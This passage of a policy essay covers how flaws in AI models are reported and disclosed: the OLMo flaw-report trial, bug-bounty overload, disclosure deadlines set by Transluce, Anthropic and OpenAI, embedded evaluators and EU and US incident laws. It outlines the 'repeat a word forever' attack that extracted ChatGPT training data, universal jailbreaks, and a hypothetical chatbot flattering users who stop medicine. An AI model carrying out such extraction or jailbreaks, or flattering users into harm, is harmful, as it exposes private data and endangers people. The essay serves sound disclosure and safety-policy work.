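Another participant, a policy researcher, noticed that the model card could be read as supporting the use of OLMo for legal advice. The researcher showed that the model readily gave such advice, some of it wrong or invented. The reviewers revised the card to say that the model was not for this purpose.

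McGregor and colleagues say the revised card makes it much less likely that responsible users will repeat the mistake of lawyers who filed court papers citing cases a chatbot had invented. They didn't measure this. The model had not changed, so a lawyer who never reads the card would get the same answers as before. The institute had already ruled out legal advice in another document, which the participants had not seen, so part of the flaw was that two of the institute's documents disagreed.

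The reviewers also found a problem in their own setup. OLMo ran with WildGuard, a separate model that detects harmful requests and answers. The reviewers had expected the system to always refuse when WildGuard detected a harmful request. Instead, it asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, which didn't always work. Many reports reflected this setup, although participants couldn't see it. Outsiders who test a commercial chatbot also struggle to tell whether the model or the surrounding system is at fault.

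The panel that made the decisions was not independent. Cattell and colleagues had planned for independent experts to mediate between participants and the developer, but the panel at the event consisted of staff from the developer, the Allen Institute, and from its affiliate for safety assessment, the UL Research Institutes. Volunteer ombudspeople gave useful support by looking at disputes from the participants' side and helping them improve their reports. The event therefore tested a developer's own review process with some mediation, but not an independent appeal.

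The trial also provides little evidence of how a commercial developer would behave. OLMo is one of the most open language models, and the Allen Institute had agreed to examine it in public. A company with paying customers has reason to write a narrower card, dispute embarrassing findings and keep its usage data confidential. It would probably also handle reports online, whereas McGregor and colleagues say their event would have failed without the chance to talk participants through problems in real time.

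Their account is also an assessment by insiders, since the authors include staff from both institutes, as well as Cattell and Ghosh, who had helped design the process. It is good evidence that complete logging is practical and that some security researchers can learn to write statistical reports with coaching. The event could not show whether a company would accept an outside panel's ruling against it.

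### The burden of review

McGregor and colleagues compare judging a flaw report to a small peer review. Their reviewers had to consult legal experts and work out whether a chemical formula described a dangerous substance. Some answers would be harmful or harmless depending on why the user wanted them, and others would be illegal in one country but acceptable in another. To save time, the reviewers did quick checks first and gave a full review only to reports that passed.

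A popular chatbot would attract reports on many more subjects. McGregor and colleagues suggest that if a developer can't judge reports about a particular use, it should prohibit that use and train the model to refuse it. This would reduce the work of reviewing reports, but everyone would lose that use because the developer lacks reviewers.

Reports to software bounty programs can quickly exceed the capacity to review them. In an earlier 2026 post, GitHub described a sharp increase in reports that showed no real security impact. Some had no working demonstration, and others described theoretical attacks that proved unworkable when examined. GitHub did not object to researchers using AI tools, but it wanted them to verify the results before submitting them.

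In July, GitHub (2026) restructured the program. It created a permanent invitation-only tier for researchers with good records and set lower fixed payments for everyone else:

| Severity | Public program | Invitation-only program | Findings needed to qualify for an invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

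A researcher needs to meet only one of these thresholds. GitHub also limited how many reports people without a sufficient record on HackerOne could submit, to reduce low-effort and AI-generated reports.

Other programs cut back further. The Internet Bug Bounty paused new submissions because of an influx of AI-assisted research, according to SecurityWeek. Apple capped open reports in August (Ticong, 2026, *Apple Caps Bug-Bounty Reports After AI Slop Flood*). In October, Google temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty. Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, attributes the pause to invalid AI-generated submissions that overwhelmed reviewers. Google had already complained in March about reports of hallucinated bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many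 reports*).

Many AI-assisted reports are useful. The curl project, which develops a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026 because so many were junk. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the junk had largely disappeared by April, although almost every report still involved AI. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and about 15–16% described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as before AI tools became common. More of the remaining reports also identified ordinary bugs.

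Ending the payments may have driven away people who were submitting whatever a chatbot produced. Google and Apple were still offering rewards when they complained of junk reports, which fits that explanation. But AI tools were also improving, and curl changed reporting platforms twice in the same period. Developers of more than 20 other open-source projects told Stenberg that they had seen similar trends, which suggests that better tools were at least part of the cause. His informal poll can't separate the effect of better tools from that of ending payments.

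Good reports also take time to check. If a project goes from 100 reports a year to 200, and 15% are confirmed in both years, it has 30 vulnerabilities to fix instead of 15, and 170 other reports to assess instead of 85. A filter that removes only obvious junk would do little for this project, which needs more people or faster ways to check reports.

AI flaw programs could face a similar increase. A tool that can write a software bug report can also send a chatbot thousands of questions and produce a convincing analysis of the answers. Because anyone whose report was rejected could appeal, the independent panel might receive far more cases than Cattell and colleagues expected in 2024.

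### Reputation filters and newcomers

Many programs try to limit the number of reports by checking the reporter's record. HackerOne calculates a score called Signal from the quality of a person's submissions over the past 365 days. *Signal Requirements* lets each program set a minimum between −1.0 and 7.0, or none. Zero, the usual setting, excludes people with a poor recent record. A minimum of 1.0 requires demonstrated success, and only a minority of active researchers score above 3.0.

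McGregor and colleagues recommend a similar system for AI flaws because it would spare reviewers many unsuitable reports. Bugcrowd already used one for its commercial clients, and some participants at DEF CON competed partly to improve their standing on the platform.

People below a program's minimum can usually submit a few trial reports. GitHub said in July that newcomers could submit up to four. HackerOne's *Restricted from Submissions* now gives the limit as three, shared across every program whose minimum they don't meet. If any of a person's reports passes initial review, they get the full allowance back. Someone who uses all three without success must wait up to 90 days.

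This limit is reasonable for someone sending unchecked output to dozens of companies. It is much harsher for a nurse who has never reported a security bug but notices that several medical chatbots give wrong doses. If she reports three of them to programs that consider only security flaws, they may close her reports as "Informative" or "Not Applicable" because they are out of scope, though her observations may all be correct. She then can't submit to other programs whose minimum she doesn't meet, even if the fourth chatbot's developer would have wanted her report.

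The security engineer at DEF CON earned more than $2,000 after reviewers rejected his first reports. If he had been a newcomer under HackerOne's current rules, three early rejections could have shut him out before he learned what the reviewers wanted. An accepted $50 example might have restored his allowance, so a strict filter does less harm in a program that also recognizes small findings. He may also have had a good enough record to avoid the filter, but McGregor and colleagues don't give his history. One case also isn't enough to estimate how many useful reporters a filter would exclude.

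Some programs restrict newcomers even more. The volunteer security team behind Node.js received more than 30 reports in a month, more than it could handle. According to Node.js' *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports*, the team first set a minimum score of 1.0. From February 19, 2026, new researchers without a score could no longer use HackerOne and had to contact the team through the messaging service Slack. Determined newcomers can still report flaws this way, but their reports are outside the system that tracks the others.

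HackerOne also requires people to verify their identity before they submit to a bug bounty. This makes it harder for someone to return under a new name, but it may discourage employees or customers who fear retaliation. They can still use the platform's unpaid disclosure programs without verification.

Weaker controls also have problems. LWN, a news site covering free software, reports that Stenberg asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banning people didn't work well either, because they could open new accounts the next day. Publicly shaming them helped somewhat.

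Stenberg's requirements in *curl security moves again* (2026) include limits on how often people can submit reports, and publication of every report, even invalid ones, once the team has dealt with it. He also expects that projects will need to share information about how reporters have behaved elsewhere. Publishing rejected reports would show newcomers what reviewers accept, and McGregor and colleagues suggest something similar. But a company might reject an AI flaw report as out of scope even though it contains a prompt that still works, so someone would have to remove dangerous details before publication.

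A reputation score predicts whether a report is worth reading, but a program can also test the report itself. GitHub requires a working demonstration from every reporter. For an AI flaw, a program could require the complete log and the number of attempts, then rerun the examples before a person looks at them. Cattell and colleagues propose automatic verification of this kind. It would catch invented outputs with little effort, and a first-time reporter could pass as easily as an expert.

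Rerunning the examples only confirms that the model produces certain answers. Someone still has to decide whether those answers are unsafe and whether the questions were a fair sample. At DEF CON, automated scoring confused participants more than it helped them, and McGregor and colleagues thought the most valuable missing feature was a way for people to label the answers themselves. A program could run automatic checks on everyone's reports and use reputation only to decide which reports to read first. Newcomers would wait longer when the queue was full, but they could still report a serious flaw.

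## Deadlines for fixing and publishing

After a developer accepts a report, it still has to fix the flaw, and the reporter has to decide how long to wait before publishing. A disclosure process needs several time limits rather than the single one people usually discuss, such as 90 days. A company can acknowledge a report within an hour and then take five months to decide whether it agrees.

| Time limit | Runs from | What should happen by the end |
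|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgment | Arrival of the report | The developer confirms that it has the report |
| Decision | Acknowledgment | The developer accepts the flaw, rejects it or asks for more data |
| Fix | Acceptance | The developer repairs the flaw or puts a defense in place |
| Escalation | The first report, if nobody answers | The reporter asks a coordinator to step in |
| Publication | Private notice to the developer | The public learns that the flaw exists |
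| Technical detail | Release of the fix | The reporter publishes enough for others to reproduce the flaw |

The developer decides when to acknowledge a report, how to respond and when to fix the flaw. The reporter decides whether and when to escalate, publish and release details, so the reporter's main way to hurry the developer is the disclosure window, the time between private notice and publication.

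The decision on a reported AI flaw needs its own deadline. If requests for more data about a biased hiring model take up 80 days of a 90-day window, only ten days remain to fix it.

### Ninety days and ChatGPT's training data

AI researchers borrowed the 90-day disclosure window from software security. In 2023 a team from Google DeepMind and several universities applied it after finding that ChatGPT could reveal text from its training data.

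Language models memorize parts of their training data. Developers then train chatbots further to answer like an assistant, which hides most of the memorized text. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes a way around this extra training. The researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever. The model sometimes stopped repeating the word and produced ordinary internet text, some of it copied word for word from its training data. The attack extracted training data 150 times more often than normal use did.

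To confirm the copying, the researchers collected nine terabytes of public web text and searched it for exact matches. They recovered more than ten thousand examples for $200. *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* (2023), the team's own summary, estimates that they could have extracted about a gigabyte of training data with a bigger budget.

The team found the flaw on July 11, told OpenAI on August 30 and published on November 28, exactly 90 days after the notice. The public learned of the flaw 140 days after its discovery, and OpenAI could do nothing for the first 50 days because it didn't know. Some of the delay in telling OpenAI may have been unavoidable, since Nasr and colleagues say they did not realize at first that the text was training data.

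In early August, several independent researchers found the same trick, and at least one posted about it publicly, again without recognizing the training data in the output. So the method was already public when the 90 days began, and secrecy hid only the fact that it could reveal training data.

The attack no longer worked by the time the study was published. But *Ai researchers talked chatgpt into coughing up some of its training data* (2023) quotes the researchers' warning that the underlying weaknesses were much harder to patch: models memorize text, and users can push them off their assistant-like behavior. The later version of the study, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports two attacks that undo a model's extra training. As with Cylance's malware detector, the developer had time to block one method,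 but the weakness remained.

The researchers still had good reason to publish. They wanted to warn companies against using language models for privacy-sensitive work without extreme safeguards, and companies could act on that warning even without a complete fix from OpenAI.

### Transluce's 60 days and the AEF-1 standard

Organizations that evaluate AI models regularly find flaws, so they need a standing rule for disclosing them. Several of these organizations belong to the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes the standard AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. Requirement 5.4, as Transluce summarizes it, is that evaluators must publish and follow a responsible disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find. Transluce wrote its August 2026 policy to meet that requirement. The 60-day limit is Transluce's own, and another evaluator could presumably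 comply with a different one.

For security vulnerabilities in publicly available systems, Transluce tells the developer first and generally publishes within 60 days. It will wait longer only if both sides agree and the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If the flaw may transfer to other models, Transluce may also tell other developers and the platforms that host the affected models.

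A security vulnerability must have a feasible fix, be reproducible and be widely considered undesirable, and malicious actors must be able to use it to cause concrete harm soon. Transluce counts a small minority of weaknesses in models' safeguards as security vulnerabilities, including universal jailbreaks and weaknesses that expose dangerous biological or hacking abilities.

Transluce does not guarantee developers advance notice of behavioral flaws, such as deception and sycophancy (flattery). It decides case by case, based on whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it within a reasonable time, and whether secrecy would help or harm the public. Transluce may publish without warning the developer if publicity would help people choose a safer product and give attackers little.

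The exceptions change the schedule a good deal:

- **Dangerous information.** Transluce may withhold details that would mainly help malicious actors, such as instructions for chemical or biological weapons, especially when nobody can patch the system. It may give the developer more detail than the public.
- **Test integrity.** Transluce aims to supply reproducible examples but may keep some attack prompts back, so that it can later check whether the developer fixed the general problem.
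- **Binding agreements.** When a developer gives Transluce privileged access, a non-disclosure agreement may override the policy. Transluce promises only to follow its spirit as far as the agreement allows.
- **Privacy.** Transluce may remove sensitive personal information.

Transluce may also skip advance notice to developers that offer no safe harbor or that retaliate against researchers.

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write AEF-1, also keeps a set of test tasks that it shares with nobody. It checks whether models do worse on these than on tasks other people have seen.

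The weak point in Transluce's policy is that it defines a flaw as a security vulnerability only if a fix is feasible. Suppose Transluce finds a universal jailbreak in an open-weight model. The policy lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities, but no fix can reach the copies people have already downloaded. A strict reading of the definition would put this jailbreak in the case-by-case category, although it may be more dangerous than one a developer could block right away. Transluce could still withhold the prompts as dangerous information, but the developer couldn't tell from the policy whether to expect 60 days, no notice or an indefinite wait.

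### Anthropic's move to 30 or 45 days

On November 16, 2026, Anthropic announced shorter deadlines for the vulnerabilities it reports to other software makers. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) applies them to reports sent on or after January 1, 2027. Reports already open on that date keep their old deadlines.

| Period | Until the end of 2026 | From January 2027 |
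|---|---|---|
| Publication, high and critical severity | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication, all other severities | 90 days | 45 days |
| Escalation to a coordinator if nobody responds | 30 days | 15 days |
| Full technical detail after a patch is available | 45 days | 30 days |
| Publication if attackers are already using the flaw | 7 days | 7 days |

The change is largest for makers who don't answer. A coordinator who joined on day 30 previously had 60 days to find the maker and help arrange a repair, but will have only 15 days for a serious flaw. Makers who patch quickly keep some protection, because Anthropic withholds the full details for another 30 days while users install the patch.

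Anthropic gives two reasons. AI models can now help write fixes, and if one model can find a bug, someone else using another model is increasingly likely to find it too. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve but gives no rate, and the right window depends heavily on that rate.

If an outsider has a 0.5% chance of finding a given bug each day, the chance of rediscovery within *T* days is 1 − 0.995^*T*, or about 14% in 30 days and 36% in 90. If better tools raise the daily chance to 2%, the figures become 45% and 84%. At the higher rate, an outsider will probably find the bug within a 90-day disclosure period, while the people who could defend themselves still don't know about it.

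Publishing a flaw reveals it to every attacker. A shorter deadline helps if it gets the patch out sooner, or if users can protect themselves without one. If the maker needs 60 days whatever the deadline, publishing on day 30 gives every attacker a month to exploit an unpatched flaw that only some of them would have found.

Anthropic will negotiate a schedule for critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update, and for flaws that require a change to a technical specification. It also promises to include guidance with each report and, where possible, a patch. Before sending one project a large number of findings, it agrees on a pace with the maintainers. The new deadlines don't cover bugs found by AI that no person has reviewed, such as those from its free scanning service, OSS Scanner. Anthropic didn't give a deadline for those bugs (Zorz, 2026, *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure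 deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*).

Anthropic also hasn't always kept to the old 90-day limit. In November, some serious flaws it had reported more than 90 days earlier were still unpublished, and it gave their maintainers another 30 days. When a reporter extends a deadline that has arrived, the next maker feels less pressure to meet its own, although publishing a dangerous bug just to look consistent would be worse.

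### OpenAI's five stages

A month earlier, OpenAI had proposed a plan with no fixed number of days. The plan came from a two-month response to two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The security company Calif found one of the flaws with an OpenAI model, and Wiz, another security company, independently found both. This is only one case, but it is the kind of rediscovery that worries Anthropic.

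Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise, and OpenAI has a five-stage response*, describes the stages, which are for critical flaws that affect many products at once:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix, then use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Organizations that can protect others get a head start. A hosting provider might test a temporary defense, for example.
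3. The group brings in government agencies.
4. Once the plans are stable, maintainers tell more distributors and service providers.
5. After the patch is out, the group publishes guidance and helps people install it.

The maintainers decide which organizations learn of a flaw early, based on each organization's role in protecting users, how much time it needs and whether it can keep the flaw secret. They reconsider the schedule if attackers use the flaw, if it leaks, if a public patch reveals it, or if slow repair is putting users at greater risk.

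OpenAI asked maintainers and researchers how long disclosure windows should be. Its plan sets no deadline, which suits a flaw like PHP's, where thousands of organizations have to act in the right order. The response to that flaw took twice as long as Anthropic's new limit for serious bugs. But without a deadline, a maintainer who makes slow progress can keep the group waiting until somebody argues that the delay has become dangerous. Under Anthropic's approach, whoever wants more time has to justify it.

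### Which reasons apply to flaws in AI

Both plans cover software bugs found with AI. Neither sets a deadline for flaws in AI models, so Anthropic's 30-day deadline doesn't apply to Anthropic when someone reports a jailbreak of Claude. OpenAI also excludes model behavior from its policy on assigning CVE numbers. In its policy on reports about its own systems, Anthropic tells researchers not to reveal a vulnerability without notice from the company, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic also says it fully supports researchers' right to publish.

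Different people probably often find the same jailbreak independently. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) cite research by one of them that combined simple, public techniques to find tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on disclosure policy, describes another jailbreak that took an expert six hours to develop.

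If a model has 200 working jailbreaks, keeping one secret or blocking it does little to protect the public, because attackers can still use the other 199. A report is therefore valuable mainly if it helps the developer block a whole family of attacks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that some defenses can do this given a few examples, so they reject Google's view that such repairs necessarily take long-term effort.

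Fast repair is another reason to set short deadlines for hosted models. A developer can add a filter to its own servers and protect every user that day, without users installing anything. Technical details are usually held back after a patch to give users time to install it. That reason is weaker here, unless the same attack works on another developer's model or on copies people run themselves. Retraining is slower, and rushing it may break something else.

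For behavioral flaws such as flattery, rediscovery hardly matters because, as with the biased hiring model, there is no attacker to keep out.

### A jailbreak and a flattering chatbot

Two invented cases illustrate how much this affects the choice of deadline. In the first, a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that makes a hosted chatbot help with cyberattacks. The developer blocks the reported prompts on day 20 and finishes a defense against the underlying method on day 70.

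In the other case, a researcher finds that a chatbot praises users who say they have decided to stop taking prescribed medicine. This happens in 2,000 conversations a day. The developer needs 40 days to confirm the pattern. On day 50 the developer adds an instruction that halves the rate, and it releases a retrained model on day 150.

| Publication | Jailbreak | Flattery | Harmful conversations before the public hears |
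|---|---|---|---|
| Day 30 | Reported prompts blocked, variations still work | Developer still checking the evidence | 60,000 |
| Day 60 | Wider defense ten days away | Rate halved, retrained model 90 days away | 110,000 |
| Day 90 | Wider defense in place for 20 days | Rate halved, retrained model 60 days away | 140,000 |

With the jailbreak, a researcher who publishes everything on day 30 gives attackers a method that still works with small changes. Waiting 90 days avoids this but leaves governments and business customers unaware for three months that the safeguards have failed. The researcher can do better by announcing on day 30 or 60 that a universal jailbreak exists and how serious it is, and keeping the prompts private until the wider defense is ready. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose much the same for non-disclosure agreements. They think these should cover full prompts and harmful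 answers but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

In practice, the disclosure window for a reported jailbreak may never end. Anthropic's and OpenAI's bounties for biological jailbreaks both require non-disclosure agreements with no end date, and established testing organizations find that developers set repair schedules alone and don't guarantee to act. A reporter outside those programs may get no answer. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that its model gave step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He had received only an automated reply by the time he and Gleave published their article in August 2026. Under Anthropic's new rule for software, a coordinator would have been told about an unanswered report after 15 days.

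Anthropic's program for jailbreaks that get hacking help from its Fable 5 model shows that other terms are possible. It is open to anyone and involves no non-disclosure agreement or payment. Researchers can report the same jailbreak to other affected companies, and can publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly forced the model offline over its hacking abilities. They want a similar channel for biological and chemical risks.

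In the flattery case, however, the developer can't retrain the model within any of the three deadlines, so the longer windows mostly add harm. Moving publication from day 30 to day 90 adds 80,000 conversations with people who had no warning. With a warning, some users would check with a doctor, and a clinic that had recommended the chatbot could stop recommending it, though many users would never see the warning and others would ignore it.

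By Transluce's factors, this flaw is a strong candidate for early publication because the full repair is slow, attackers gain nothing, and public knowledge helps users protect themselves. The best argument for some delay is that the researcher could be wrong. On day 30 the developer is still checking, and a false report might frighten people away from a chatbot that was giving them sound advice. Two or three weeks would be enough for the developer to point out mistakes in the sample. The researcher could then publish with the developer's reply, even if the flaw had not been repaired.

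When evaluators decide case by case, a developer can't plan around a notice period it may not get, and two evaluators could treat the same flaw in opposite ways. Evaluators could reduce these problems by promising a short, fixed comment period for every behavioral flaw, with an exception for urgent danger.

### When no fix is coming

A deadline speeds up a repair only if the developer can fix the flaw. In 2023, nobody could guarantee that a language model had memorized none of its training data, and another 90 days would not have changed that. In such cases, a deadline may encourage a superficial patch, because the developer can report progress by blocking the published examples.

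Deadlines fail in a different way when a model's weights are public. Nasr and colleagues also shared their results with the developers of the downloadable models they tested, including LLaMA, Falcon and Mistral, but for copies that people have already downloaded, publication on day 91 is no safer than on day 31. If the flaw mainly helps attackers, the details may have to stay private for as long as people use the model. If it mainly harms the people running the model, they need the warning as soon as the report is reliable.

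Many products may also depend on one model. *Policy Pulse* argues that existing disclosure timelines weren't designed for a single flaw that can affect hundreds of millions of downstream users. This scale is a reason for longer deadlines, since more businesses need time to prepare, but also for shorter ones, since more people are exposed in the meantime.

If a flaw can't be fixed soon, or at all, the deadline could instead require the developer to say whether it accepts the flaw, what partial defenses it will add and what users should avoid. The reporter would then publish that information without the working method for exploiting the flaw. Anthropic's negotiated schedules for hard-to-fix software are a precedent, but negotiations need an end date too, or the developer can prolong them. A short extension that lapses unless the developer shows progress would rightly make the developer justify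 the delay.

### Redactions and delays for embedded evaluators

All these deadlines depend on the reporter being free to publish at the end. Evaluators who work inside a company often lack that freedom, because they accept limits on what they may reveal in return for access to internal systems and unreleased models that outsiders can't test.

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of evaluation organizations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want embedded evaluators to be able to release their findings and evidence, subject only to a time-limited redaction process. The company could redact material only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, privacy, security or public safety. The signatories also ask for protection from retaliatory lawsuits and for funding that continues when the findings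 are unflattering.

Anthropic announced its terms in October, in *An update on independent evaluators*. Six staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, received access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Other evaluators have less access and weaker rights to publish.

Two METR reports show that formal rights don't predict how much the public will see. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. METR had much greater access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and could state its main conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted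 most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

The difference in access probably explains much of this. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of one report, so they had fewer secrets to reveal. The assessment of AI research drew on far more sensitive material. Its readers can learn METR's conclusions but can't check most of the reasoning.

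METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers who know that key evidence is missing can discount the report or press the company for more. SecureBio makes the same disclosure when it withholds material. It lets developers see reports in advance and identify confidential business information, but doesn't let them hide poor performance or unfavorable findings.

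OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers assessments by METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. The four publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) adds that its six staff may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their four months of work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behavior such as deception and manipulation. If Transluce finds a flaw during the review, its exception for binding agreements may apply instead of its usual practice.

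OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot program appears much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that the program doesn't meet the pledge, but he welcomes the program and considers the evaluators credible.

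After a 60-day delay, the evaluator can publish in full. A redaction may last forever unless the agreement sets an end date, which is why the Forum asks for time limits in its letter. A delay is usually enough for a flaw that the developer is fixing. A permanent redaction makes more sense for a trade secret or a weapon recipe, which remain unsafe to publish after the flaw is fixed.

Evaluators may also restrain themselves because they want to be invited back. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 does nothing about this pressure. He also criticizes its employment check, which covers current work for the company or a direct competitor but not pending job offers. METR's October assessment of Anthropic recorded no such employment, although one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, and Bak-Coleman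 doesn't show that they altered the findings.

He proposes a comparison with medical and scientific journals, which commonly require authors to declare interests from recent years. *PNAS*, for example, requires authors to declare interests from the past 48 months. Such a rule would help readers judge why an evaluator accepted a delay. But the company would still decide who gets access next time, so an evaluator who depends on that access would still have a reason to agree when the company asks for another month.

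## When developers must notify governments

Missing Transluce's 60-day deadline or Anthropic's 30-day one is not illegal. Several recent laws set binding deadlines for telling a government about certain events, though not for fixing or publishing a flaw. *Get Ready* (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, 2026) contrasts one of these laws, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, with the mostly voluntary sharing that came before it.

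An outsider's report can start one of these deadlines, because the developer may learn of the event from it. Most reports won't do so, because the laws mainly cover harm that has already happened and attacks already under way.

| Law | Who must report | Event | First deadline | Recipient | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Serious incident | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authorities, or the EU's AI Office for some systems | No practical effect before December 2027 |
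| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incident | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | In force |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act, Article 14 | Manufacturers of software and connected devices | Actively exploited vulnerability or severe security incident | 24 hours | National security response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency | In force since September 11, 2026 |
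| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or a public safety agency in the 24-hour case | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

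### High-risk systems in the EU

High-risk systems under the AI Act include software that ranks job applicants and many AI components of medical devices. DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition of a serious incident, which is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
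- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm adds that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined.

The 15 days are a maximum. According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it. It can send an incomplete report first. The provider must then investigate, but if the investigation would alter the system in a way that could hide the cause, it must tell the authorities beforehand. A developer that normally patches a model within hours would be wise to notify them before patching.

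Article 73 has no high-risk systems to cover until the rules that define them take effect. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed those rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready, though it didn't postpone Article 73 itself. The rules now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. A system already on the market by then generally stays outside the rules until its design changes significantly.

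The same regulation redirects some reports to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. These reports mainly concern systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model and systems inside very large online platforms.

Once Article 73 takes effect, some flaw reports could require the provider to file an incident report. Discrimination may count as a serious incident even if it injures no one, because it can breach fundamental rights. If a researcher shows that a hiring model has already marked down real applicants for being women, the provider has learned of a possible serious incident, and the 15-day reporting period may begin. If the researcher used only invented applications, the provider could reply that no incident has occurred, but it would have to check its own records to know.

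### General-purpose models with systemic risk

Article 55 covers the most advanced general-purpose models, whose reach or effects could cause large-scale harm in the EU. Their providers must track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* says this duty has applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission could begin enforcing it a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

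The Act gives no number of days. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which companies can sign to help show that they comply, does:

| Result of the incident | Initial report within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

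Each period starts when the company learns or reasonably suspects that its model was involved. The company must then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Commission issued a form for these reports on November 4, 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

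Under the code, companies should also look for incidents in research papers, social media and incident databases, and tell users and other outsiders about any direct reporting channels. The code doesn't require anyone to create a channel for flaws that have caused no harm.

A flaw can still reach the AI Office through another part of the code. Before releasing a model, a company gives the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has seriously undermined this explanation. One example in the code is a near miss, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't.

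Suppose a company argues that its safeguards against biological misuse make the risk acceptable, and a researcher then finds a universal jailbreak that defeats them. Even though nobody has been hurt, the company should update its report, because its argument no longer holds. This is the closest any of these laws and codes comes to mandatory flaw reporting. But the company itself judges whether its argument has failed, and it only has to finish the update within "a reasonable amount of time". Companies must also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions, so the AI Office might first learn of the jailbreak from one of those updates.

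### Vulnerabilities that attackers are using

The Cyber Resilience Act has the shortest deadlines. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure becomes available. For a severe security incident, the final report is due within a month.

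These notifications go through a single online platform to the security response team in the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, normally receives them at the same time. The national team then shares them with its counterparts in other countries where the product is available, but it can delay this for security reasons.

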